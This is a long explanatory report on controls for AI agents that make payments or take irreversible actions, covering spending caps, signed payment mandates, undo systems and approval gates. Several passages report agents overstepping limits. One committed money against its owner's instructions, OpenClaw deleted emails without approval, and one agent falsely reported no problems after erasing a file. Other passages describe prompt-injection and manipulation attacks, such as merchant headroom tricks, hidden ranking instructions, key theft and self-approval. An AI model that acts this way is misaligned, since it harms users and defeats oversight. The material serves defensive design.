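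Spending caps are harder to apply to promises of payment. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent one evening in January 2026 to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent searched for people connected with the event, texted them and had a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had secured a place by agreeing to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. This went against Heyneman's instructions, and he didn't have the money. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

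It isn't clear that anyone manipulated the agent. Andrew Lee, whose company made it, told CBS News in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. The agent may have made a mistake, been persuaded by a sales pitch, or both. Either way, a $500 limit on its owner's card would not have prevented the commitment, because the agent made it in a text conversation, without making a payment.

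Software can count some commitments against a spending cap. If the agent has to use a booking or contract tool, the tool can charge the full obligation at signing, so a year's subscription at $30 a month uses up $360 immediately. But an agent that can send free text can promise anything in it, and ordinary code can't reliably tell a promise from a polite enquiry. Lee suggested to The Star's original reporters that the agent could draft any number of emails but have to check before sending one. That would probably have prevented the Davos sponsorship, but no emails would have gone out while Heyneman slept.

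### Choosing the number

An operator can base a per-transaction cap on purchases the agent made when nobody was manipulating it. If the cap is set at the amount that, for example, 99% of those purchases fall below, its false denial rate is 1%.

The table uses an invented but fairly typical pattern, in which half of all purchases cost less than $40 and a few cost far more. (The amounts follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1.)

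| Cap per purchase | Honest purchases blocked | Their share of honest spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 18.0% | 53% |
| $200 | 5.4% | 27% |
| $300 | 2.2% | 16% |
| $500 | 0.6% | 6% |
| $1,000 | 0.06% | 1% |

Operators are likely to overlook the right-hand column. A $200 cap blocks only about one purchase in 19, but those purchases make up more than a quarter of the spending and may well include the orders the business most needs. The software can pass blocked purchases to a person so that they aren't lost, but this takes staff time.

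A tighter cap blocks more honest purchases and a looser one loses more to fraud, so the operator can look for the cheapest point between them. Let N be the number of honest purchases a month, h the cost of each blocked one, and F(c) the share of honest purchases at or below a cap of c. Let q be the chance that a persuader succeeds in a given month, and k the number of full-size payments they get before someone stops them. The expected monthly cost is:

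h × N × (1 − F(c)) + q × k × c

If an agent makes 1,000 purchases a month, each blocked purchase costs $5, and there is a 10% chance each month of a successful fraud involving three payments, the cheapest cap is about $420 per payment. It costs $173 a month, made up of $47 in blocked purchases and $126 in expected fraud losses. A $200 cap would cost $329 a month, and a $1,000 cap would cost $303.

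Hardly anyone knows q, the chance that persuaders will succeed against their own agent, but the best cap does not depend on it very much. If the true chance is 1% a month instead of 10%, the best cap rises from about $420 to about $790. A tenfold error in q therefore changes the cap by less than a factor of two, at least with this pattern of spending. A business that could not survive the worst case should set the cap lower than this calculation suggests, because an average hides that risk.

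A real record of 200 purchases contains only about one in the top 0.5%, so it gives little evidence for where to set a very permissive cap. The record may also include purchases that somebody manipulated. If the cap rises automatically with recent spending, a patient persuader can raise it by getting the agent to spend slightly more each week.

The same method works for a daily cap if the operator sorts daily totals instead of single purchases. If the agent has only one known task, the operator doesn't need a purchase history. Someone who wants a camera for no more than $50 should give the agent a $50 cap that expires after the purchase.

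### Signed limits in Google's payments protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it designed to attach limits like that one to individual purchases. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2, which adds payments that an agent makes while its user is away, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

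The limits sit in "mandates", digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the user's absence works like this:

1. The shopping agent drafts an "open" mandate for the payment and another for the goods, each listing the user's limits.
2. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, shows these limits to the user, who approves them. The approval produces the signature.
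3. The user leaves. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a checkout that states the price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that specific checkout.
5. The credential provider, which plays the role of the wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. It releases the payment details only if every limit holds. The merchant does the same for the goods.

All of these checks must run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model elsewhere. This makes the credential provider a proper enforcement point. The merchant's check gives less protection when the merchant is the one persuading the agent.

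AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the available limits. An amount range caps a single payment and a budget caps the total. A recurrence rule sets how often the agent may reuse the mandate and, optionally, how many times. Other limits restrict the payees, the payment methods and the dates. The documentation's example of recurrence allows one payment a month, 12 times. If each payment were also capped at $80, at most $960 would be at risk. If the mandate instead allowed payments on demand, with no budget and no maximum count, the agent could keep making $80 payments as long as the mandate was valid.

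The documentation notes that checking a budget or a recurrence rule requires tracking earlier payments. The specification also forbids a shopping agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. That rule depends on the agent's compliance, and the specification describes the agent as a potential attacker, so the rule acts as a backstop only if the credential provider keeps its own count of payments.

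### Tests of the protocol

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) identifies 48 threats in version 0.2, including reuse of a single mandate. It scores this threat 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents could use the mandate at once, which is the same problem as with the $100,000 budget. Both scores are medium severity.

The researchers built attacks for all eight threats rated high. In one, a user wants a camera for at most $50 and won't be present for the purchase. Part of the shopping agent is meant to compare the draft mandate with the user's request and raise an alarm if they differ. The rule for this check exists only as a prompt, and a software update has loosened its wording to accept differences that the context seems to justify.

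The merchant supplies that context, claiming in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be settled at checkout. Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent copies this into a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money, and the loosened check does not flag it. The trusted screen shows the $80 as headroom for a $50 camera. The user approves, and the merchant charges $80.

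Every signature in this attack is valid, and the cap works as designed. But the merchant persuaded the agent before the cap existed, so the cap was set at the wrong amount. The fraud still costs the user only $30 on this purchase and could not have exceeded the $80 ceiling. With an unlimited card, nothing would have stopped the merchant from charging more.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted screen show the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and refuse any maximum above the limit the user gave. The number should come directly from the user, not from the agent's judgement. The attack requires the loosened prompt, a dishonest merchant and an inattentive user all at once. The researchers ran it on a testbed they built themselves, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their test shows that the attack is possible, but doesn't measure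 how often it would work on real shoppers.

An earlier test shows how a persuader can change an agent's choice without exceeding the spending cap. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the shopper's request. Without the instruction, the agent never ranked an unsuitable product first. The sample is tiny, the model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) is from 2025, and the researchers measured rankings rather than completed purchases. Still, if the promoted shoes cost less than the cap, no check on the amount would block the purchase.

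Donald Kossmann, whose company Chargebacks911 handles payment disputes for merchants, expects this to be the usual pattern. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, he warns that a manipulated purchase "still appears fully authorized and policy-compliant". He still lists spending limits, permitted categories and suppliers, and expiry dates among the controls a company should insist on before connecting an agent to its credit. Restricting suppliers helps more here than lowering the cap, because a persuader who can't become an approved supplier has less to gain from a high ranking.

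### What card networks and banks ask for

Card networks have started to require spending limits but do not set the amounts. A legal alert on Mondaq describes rules and guidance for agent payments that Visa and Mastercard issued in 2026, and gives details for Visa. A company that lets users pay through agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce transaction controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Such a rule should hold an agent to $50 if that is what the user authorised, but it does not protect a user who authorises "whatever it takes".

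The lawyers advise these companies to specify amounts, merchants or categories, and timing, and to pause for confirmation when a merchant or an amount is unusual. They expect disputes over whatever the user didn't specify. Following the network's rules should protect a company from the network's fines, but a customer can still sue the company for exceeding its authority.

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for shopping by AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the principles aim to give customers and merchants choice and control over how they pay and get paid. The banks write that consumers fear an agent may "spend too much" or lose their money to scams. In a separate PYMNTS survey, only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent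 both shop and pay.

The Romanian news programme Știrile ProTV reports that the banks want regulators to require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, openness about how agents decide, and protection for customer data. None of these would directly limit a loss, but two people the programme interviewed described more practical measures. An IT worker had set a spending limit for the agent that buys his shampoo and shower gel, and an anti-fraud specialist advised viewers to decide on a daily maximum before letting an agent pay their bills.

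The banks warn that some providers may favour payment methods with weaker safeguards. The concern is sound, even though banks have an interest in keeping payments on cards and accounts. If an agent has a $500 limit on its card but can also pay from a crypto wallet, a persuader will ask for crypto. The operator needs either one cap that covers every payment method or a rule that limits the agent to one method.

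## Telling reversible actions from irreversible ones

A spending cap counts every dollar the same, even though a company can get some payments back with a phone call and can't recover others. Non-financial harms also differ in whether they can be undone. If someone persuades an agent to change a document, the document's owner can restore the old text, but if the agent gives a stranger a password, nobody can undo the disclosure. An operator who knows which actions are reversible can let the agent take those freely and keep stricter limits for the rest.

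### Measuring reversibility

Reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how long the action can still be undone, how much money or effort undoing it takes, and how much of the original state comes back. For a safeguard, an action counts as reversible if operators know in advance how long they have and what undoing it will take, and can accept any damage that remains.

| Action | Time available to undo it | Cost of undoing it | What comes back |
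|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | As long as an earlier version exists | Seconds of work | The whole file |
| File deletion | Until the system erases its copy, if it kept one | Seconds to days of work | Whatever the last copy held |
| Sent email | A few seconds, if the service delays sending | Almost nothing | Everything within the delay, nothing after it |
| Disclosed secret | None | Replacing the password or key | Nothing, though a new password prevents further use |
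| Credit card payment | Weeks or months, through a dispute | Paperwork, and perhaps returning the goods | Often the full price, if the dispute succeeds |
| Bank wire transfer | Until the bank accepts the order | A cancellation request | Everything before acceptance, and little that is certain afterwards |
| Crypto transfer | None once the network confirms it | Not applicable | Whatever the recipient chooses to return |
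| Signed contract | Depends on its terms and local law | Fees or a settlement | Release from future duties, at best |

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the system. Deleting a file is permanent on a computer that has never made a backup, but harmless on one that made a backup this morning. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for giving agents an undo function, points out that software can make deleting an email reversible by copying the message first. Software has no similar way to recall an email someone has already received.

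### The rule and how often it interrupts

Under a reversibility limit, the enforcement point lets reversible actions run. It may block an irreversible action outright, hold it for a set time, or send it to a person for approval.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common approach. The software first refuses anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and passes the rest to a human. They sort actions by impact as well as reversibility. Impact matters because sending a thank-you note is irreversible but harmless, while taking a shop's website offline for an afternoon is reversible but expensive.

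Some organisations already work roughly this way. According to TinyFish, a software vendor that publishes a magazine about agents, an Australian government standard calls for intervention particularly for irreversible actions, and the coding platform GitLab decides whether to stop a tool call by checking if it reads, writes or deletes.

The rule is practical only if irreversible actions are rare. The largest count so far seems to be in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would have to stop four times.

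Many agents will be far from that average. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and sampling individual calls gives extra weight to coding jobs that edit files repeatedly. If a support agent makes five calls per ticket and the last one emails the customer, 20% of its calls are irreversible, and the rule would interrupt it on every ticket. Claude also classified each call separately, so the figure misses permanent harm that builds up over several calls. And 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, so operators may already have removed some of the most dangerous tools.

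### Who assigns the label

An operator can write a fixed list of reversible actions. A persuader can't change the list by persuading the agent, but may find an action that is wrongly listed as reversible. Suppose the list includes opening a web page, on the grounds that this only reads data. An attacker could plant text instructing the agent to open a page on the attacker's site with a customer's phone number in the address. The attacker's server would record the address, and the disclosure couldn't be undone.

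Lists of computer commands have the same weakness. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that filters that judge a command by its text had contributed to the misuse in 52 of them. An operator can block the standard delete command, `rm`, but the agent can still delete the same file with `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python. A single command can also do different things depending on its inputs, and attackers have used this to run their own code through approved commands.

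A tool's maker can label which of its actions are reversible. The maker knows what the tool does, including its less obvious effects, but not what depends on those effects in a particular company. For example, a change to the bank account in a supplier's record is easy to reverse, unless the company's weekly payment goes to the new account first. A dishonest maker can also label a harmful tool as safe, so an operator should rely only on labels from makers it already trusts.

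A classifier, usually another language model, can label actions that nobody listed in advance. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, uses a classifier to allow or block the small share of actions that its lists and isolated test environments don't cover. Its engineers run the same case repeatedly and look for inconsistent answers. They take a case that passes six times and fails four as a sign that the classifier's instructions are too vague. A persuader who could try such a case three times would have a 94% chance of getting through at least once. If the classifier reads the conversation, the persuader can also try to persuade it directly, for instance by claiming that the customer database is only a test copy.

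Mislabelled actions either run unchecked or create needless approval requests. Suppose 80 of 10,000 actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample. A classifier that misses 10% of these lets eight irreversible actions run without a check. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,920 reversible actions, the approver gets 496 false alarms along with 72 real cases, so about seven in eight requests are unnecessary. The misses matter most when someone is manipulating the agent, because a persuader who finds one can keep using it. Treating every unlabelled action as irreversible reduces misses but adds false alarms.

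### Making an action reversible

Engineers can often turn a permanent action into a reversible one. The simplest way is to have the agent write a draft, such as an email, that someone else sends. Similarly, according to TinyFish, GitHub's coding agent can propose a change to a program but can't merge its own proposal into the main version. With a staging copy, the agent works on a duplicate, and the original stays the same until somebody accepts the result. A snapshot records the state of a whole system so that software can restore it later. Soft deletion hides a record but keeps it for perhaps 30 days before erasing it.

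When nobody can restore the old state, a compensating transaction may offset the action, as cancelling offsets a hotel booking. Huang and Zhou recommend the saga, an arrangement from database engineering in which every step of a long task has its own compensating action. If the fourth step goes wrong, the software runs the compensations for the first three. Compensation is usually incomplete. After a cancellation, the hotel may keep a fee, and it still has the guest's name and travel dates.

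Patil and colleagues proposed undo as a general safeguard for agents in 2024, when people typically checked an agent's output before it took effect. They argued that people can often judge a result more easily than proposed code, so it may be better to let the agent act and reverse the action if the result is bad. Their software, GoEx, pairs each action with an undo action. If it has no undo on record for a call, it prompts a language model to write one and records whether it worked. The researchers accept that the model can therefore be wrong once about each call. A developer who needs a guarantee can enter the undo actions by hand and restrict the agent to the calls they cover.

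GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. In "reversal", a language model writes a command that should undo the change. Other people can keep using the database in the meantime, but the undo may fail. To reduce that risk, the software tests the action and its undo on a small imitation of the database and reports the result to the user. In "versioning", the database holds the change open until the user accepts it or rolls it back. This is slower, but the rollback is certain to work.

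Only versioning is strictly a backstop. A model misled by a persuader may write an undo command that doesn't work, and testing the command may not reveal the fault because the same model designs the mock database used in the test.

### A filesystem that waits for the user

Undo was often missing when people needed it in the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, which cover 13 products and date from February 2024 to March 2026. Among cases where it was clear whether the user recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. Most were the agent's own mistakes, and only 21 of the 290 reports involved prompt injection. The 40% figure is probably too high for accidents in general, because people are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute.

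The researchers then built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that makes an agent's changes reversible by default. It works as follows:

1. Every command the agent runs goes through YoloFS, which covers all the files on the computer. Switching from `rm` to Python makes no difference, because both have to ask the filesystem to delete the file.
2. When a command changes a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes only the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent and leaves the original alone.
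3. YoloFS writes each change in a journal. After each command it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still see what happened.
5. At the end, the user reviews the net result and either commits it, which changes the real files, or discards it. The agent can do neither.

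Suppose an agent builds a program that relies on a component from an attacker. The component's installation script rewrites the user's settings and deletes some source code. On an ordinary computer, the damage is immediate, but under YoloFS the settings and source code stay intact until the user commits the changes, whatever the agent believes about the component.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did damage, such as a style checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, the real files survived every time, and in eight cases the agent noticed the damage in the list of changes and went back to an earlier snapshot by itself.

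In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of deployment. Another overwrote the project's settings, and the agent judged the new ones "safe and expected". Nobody was trying to persuade the agent in these tests. A persuader would try to make every harmful change look like part of the task, so the agent would probably correct itself less often. The staging copy doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, but the user has to read the final list before committing.

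YoloFS barely reduces an agent's helpfulness. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and the user had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. In a realistic programming job, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. However, the 112 tasks were single operations such as copying or deleting a file, so the user had little to review at the end.

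### Where undo fails

A staging copy can't undo a leak once an outsider has read a secret. Leaks made up 17% of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. YoloFS therefore handles reading differently from writing. When a command tries to open a file in a protected folder, such as one that holds login keys, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user, and it refuses if no answer comes. This protects only files that the agent doesn't need. If the agent needs a file, such as a customer list, the operator has to restrict how the agent can send data out.

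Reversible steps can also lead to an irreversible result. When reporters talked the Wall Street Journal's shop agent into setting every price to zero, anyone could have changed the prices back, but that would not have recovered the snacks people had already taken. Similarly, a persuader who claims that a supplier has switched banks needs only one reversible edit to the supplier's record, and the company's own payment system sends the money on Friday. Undoing the edit prevents the loss only if it happens before then, even if the database keeps old versions for a year.

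A persuader may be able to make an edit irreversible by getting the agent to destroy the earlier versions. If a system keeps the last 30 versions of a document, one harmful edit followed by 30 trivial ones removes the last good copy. Git, the tool that most programmers use to track versions, stores its history in an ordinary folder, which Zhong and colleagues warn an agent can delete or overwrite. Old versions need to be stored where the agent cannot change them, and kept for a set time instead of up to a set number.

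Undo is also worthless if nobody notices the harm in time. Let L be the loss if the harm is never repaired, K the cost of undoing it, r the share that comes back, and p the chance that someone notices while undo is still possible. Then:

Expected loss = L − p × (r × L − K)

Suppose a persuader gets an agent to corrupt records worth $10,000 to the company. A backup would restore 90% of them, for $500 of staff time. If the company has a 90% chance of noticing the corruption before the backup expires, the expected loss is $2,350. With the same backup but a 30% chance of noticing in time, it rises to $7,450.

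In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never did. The unnoticed cases typically involved covert theft of login details, so harm caused by attackers may be harder to notice than harm overall. Agents are a poor source of warnings. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and one agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

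### Getting a payment back

Whether a payer can recover a payment depends on the payment method and the law. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Under the regulation's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Reporting later raises the maximum to $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, there is no fixed limit on the consumer's losses from later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

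These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers, and a payment by the consumer's own agent probably isn't one. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official interpretation from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), covers a consumer who gives a card to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, who then exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Mondaq alert on card-network rules applies the same reasoning to AI agents. On that reading, a shopper whose agent is talked into sending $400 to a fraudster loses all of it, while a shopper who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50.

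Under the CFPB's interpretation, a transfer is unauthorised when the person making it obtained the card from the consumer by fraud. A consumer might therefore be better protected when a fraudster tricks an agent into revealing a card number and then uses it than when the fraudster persuades the agent to pay. It is unclear whether a court would regard details taken from an agent as taken from the consumer.

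Regulation Z covers credit cards. The federal statute reproduced on GovInfo limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as use without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" that brings the cardholder no benefit. An agent told to shop by its owner arguably has apparent authority even when it buys the wrong thing.

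US law also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that the buyer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The Mondaq lawyers expect the merchant to bear the loss in practice. That is fair if the merchant deceived the agent, but if a fraudster persuaded the agent to buy from an honest shop, a successful dispute only moves the loss to the shop.

Wire transfers and most business payments come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted in nearly identical form. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. An agent with the company's valid credentials would pass such a procedure no matter who had persuaded it to pay.

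Bank payments are also hard to cancel. Under Illinois's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, once a bank has accepted a payment order, the customer can cancel it only if the bank agrees or a rule of the transfer system allows it. Even after a cancellation, the recipient's bank can recover the money only as far as the law on mistake and restitution permits, according to the Louisiana text on Counsel Stack. LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019), which discusses a law firm that a hacker tricked into wiring $580,000, calls these rules "quite bank-friendly".

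Lawyers don't fully agree on how settled the division of losses between banks and customers is when an agent makes the purchase. The alert on card-network rules describes it as largely settled. Another alert on Mondaq, from autumn 2026, says it may depend on the payment method, the authority the user delegated and the facts. That alert distinguishes an agent that misread its instructions from one that a criminal has taken over, and says the two are likely to be hard to tell apart early in a dispute. It advises companies to keep records of what the user authorised and what the agent did, because whoever can reconstruct the purchase will be in the best position.

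Card issuers can choose to cover more than the law requires. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. "Incorrect" purchases may not include ones that a fraudster talked the agent into, so customers relying on this cover would need to check the terms.

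The chance of recovering a payment varies widely by method, so an operator should classify payments by method as well as by amount. A $200 credit card purchase from a shop that accepts returns might go through without approval, while a $200 wire or crypto transfer goes to an approver.

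## How a confirmation gate works

A confirmation gate holds an action until an approver other than the agent accepts it. The gate needs a trigger that selects which actions to hold, a display that shows the approver what the action will do, a limit on what the approval covers, and a rule for refusals and unanswered requests. A persuader can target any of these, and doesn't need to fool the approver if the gate never triggers.

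### What triggers the gate

The simplest trigger is a fixed list of action types. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets developers write one in a few lines. The example in UK AISI's *Tool Approval* sends every shell and Python command to a human and approves all other calls automatically. Rules can also check a call's inputs, which helps when one tool performs many kinds of action. The French company Mistral uses a broader list. Its Work agent needs approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*.

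If a gate uses a fixed list of action types that need approval, a persuader can't change the list by argument. But a thank-you note and a leaked contract can fall under the same action type, so Mistral's gate holds both for approval. A shorter list causes fewer interruptions but may miss an action that should need approval. In Inspect's example, any tool the developer forgot to list runs without approval.

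A value threshold holds only payments above a set amount for confirmation. Preferably, it counts the running total, so that splitting a payment doesn't avoid the gate. The amount has to come from the payment itself rather than from the agent. In sds-mode's *Approval policy reference*, which documents a small open-source agent project, the cost rule applies only if the agent includes a cost estimate with its request. If a persuader gets the agent to omit the estimate or lower it below the threshold, the rule won't hold the payment.

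Some actions don't fit a list or have a price. Clicking a button on a web page might open a menu or buy a car. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that uses a language model for these cases. Its "action guard" works in two stages:

1. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", clicking a button is "maybe", and scrolling is "never".
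2. The software sends every "always" action to the user and runs every "never" action. For a "maybe", a separate model reads the proposed action and the history of the task, then decides whether the user must approve it.

The judge's instructions require approval for purchases, form submissions and emails, and whenever the judge is unsure. But on the web, these usually happen through a click, so the most consequential actions depend on the judge. The judge also reads the history, which can include text from a hostile page, so a persuader can try to mislead the judge directly, as with the classifiers that label actions.

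Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system on 24 adversarial scenarios, and no attack succeeded. The tests provide little evidence about the action guard alone, because in most scenarios the agent ignored the trick or proposed a new plan. In another, the agent printed its environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys, but nothing leaked because its isolated test environment contained no keys. With the protections off, injected text persuaded the agent (running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model) to steal login keys, and also to log into its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval button therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

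A confirmation gate is weaker still if the agent decides when to trigger it. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview feature in which agents rate their confidence in their own changes to issues, the bug reports and tasks attached to a software project. High-confidence changes apply automatically, while medium- and low-confidence ones wait for a person. That's reasonable for labels, which anyone can change back. It would be a poor way to control payments, because an agent that fully believes a persuader's false story will rate its confidence as high, and the gate will let the payment through.

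Operators can combine triggers. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research and practice, cites guidance from Singapore's government that calls for approval in four situations: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. A value threshold can cover many of the high-stakes decisions, and reversibility labels cover the irreversible actions. For unusual behaviour, ordinary code can check simple facts, such as whether the company has ever paid this account before.

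### The agent that was told to ask first

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It behaved well for weeks on an unimportant test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox in February 2026, it deleted more than 200 emails.

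Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue telling the agent to stop while it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Fortune (2026) also reported the case.

This error involved no manipulation. But the instruction to ask first was only text, so the agent could still delete email without approval. A persuader could exploit the same gap, for instance with an email claiming that the owner had already approved the clean-up.

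OpenClaw also offers an enforced gate for commands that the agent runs on a real computer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs only if the policy and a list of allowed commands both permit it and, where the owner has turned on approvals, the user approves it. The owner can choose a setting that skips approvals. A gate like this on the delete function would have held the first deletion for approval, however the agent had interpreted Yue's message.

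### What the approver sees

Suppose a fraudster posing as a company's usual printing firm tells the company's payments agent that the firm has changed banks. The agent accepts this and, in good faith, requests approval for a payment to the new account. An approver who sees only the agent's summary then gets the fraudster's story from a tool they trust.

| Detail | The agent's summary | What the payment system can show |
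|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "Our usual printer" | Account ending 7731, never paid before |
| Amount | "About $4,800, as agreed" | $4,850.00 |
| Reason for the new account | "They've switched banks" | The last 14 payments went to an account ending 2046 |
| Attachment | "The March invoice" | The file itself, from an address that first wrote today |

The details in the right-hand column come from the payment that the software will carry out if the approver accepts, and from records the agent can't edit, so the agent can't misdescribe them. For an email, the approver should likewise see the full address, because a sender can attach any name to any address. The approver should also be able to open the actual attachment, because an agent may describe a file as a sales summary when it contains the whole customer list.

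Bengio and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind researchers, who expect attackers to target this weakness by getting agents to present harmless-looking summaries to people who tend to trust automated output.

An approver may still need the agent's explanation to make sense of an unfamiliar request, and GitHub's preview shows a reason for each change. The display should label the explanation as the agent's account and keep it separate from the facts. Otherwise a persuader could get the agent to write "Bank details verified" where the approver expects the system's own checks.

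According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, when the agent needs a user to sign in to a website, the user can check the site's address and a preview of the form, and inspect the live page. The password then goes straight to the remote browser and is never shown to the model.

Even if the display is accurate, the approver can't tell from it whether the printer really changed banks. Someone has to check with the printer through a channel the fraudster doesn't control.

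### What an approval covers

A careful approver can accept a correct payment and still lose the money if somebody changes the payment afterwards. A bound approval prevents this because it can be used only once and becomes void if any detail of the approved action changes.

Suppose the printer's invoice is genuine, and at 10 a.m. the approver accepts $4,850 to the account ending 2046. The company sends its payments at 4 p.m. At noon the fraudster emails about the supposed new bank, and the agent changes the account on the invoice to the one ending 7731. With an ordinary approval, the invoice is still marked "approved" and the fraudster gets the money. With a bound approval, the software does the following:

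1. When it asks for approval, it collects every detail of the payment, including the account, amount, currency and attached file, and computes a fingerprint. This is a short code that changes if any of the details change.
2. When the approver accepts, it stores the fingerprint with an expiry time.
3. Just before paying, it computes the fingerprint again from the current details.
4. If the two match, it marks the approval as used and pays. If they differ, the approval lapses and the payment goes back to the approver, with the new account on display.

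The condition for paying is:

F(action now) = F(action approved), with the approval unused and unexpired

The fingerprint F has to cover the payment details. If the agent's request contains only "pay invoice 3318" and the software fingerprints that phrase, someone can rewrite the invoice without changing the fingerprint. Each approval must also work only once, or the agent could repeat the payment, as can happen with a reused mandate in AP2.

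Strict binding also blocks legitimate changes. If a flight's price rises by $3 before the user approves it, the agent has to ask again. The software can allow for this by binding the airline and flight exactly but treating the approved price as a maximum. The approver should see that maximum, as on AP2's trusted screen.

Some systems ask for approval of a whole plan instead. In Magentic-UI, the user reads a plain-language plan and presses "Accept". Mozannar and colleagues often saw the agents do more during a step than its description implied. An agent approved to "find a hotel and check availability" may therefore start a booking, so Magentic-UI also needs its action guard. OpenAI separates permission to visit a website from approval of important actions there, so ChatGPT still needs approval to buy a ticket on a travel site the user has let it use.

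Approvers sometimes want to correct an action instead of accepting or rejecting it. Bengio and colleagues report that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers "edit" as a third choice, and that Amazon's agent service can hand control to a person who changes the inputs. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI asked for something similar. The software should compute the fingerprint after the edit, so the approval covers the corrected version.

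### Refusal and silence

If the approver refuses, the enforcement point blocks the action and tells the agent. The agent's next step is harder to control. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an optional setting sends approval requests to a second model. After a denial, OpenAI instructs the agent to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask. That instruction is also only text, so a persuaded agent may try again with a better excuse or look for a tool that has no gate.

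Repeated requests can defeat even a good gate because, as with repeated attacks on a model that usually refuses, one success is enough. The software should therefore record refusals. For example, it could show the approver any earlier refusals and block further payments to a refused account until a person reopens the matter.

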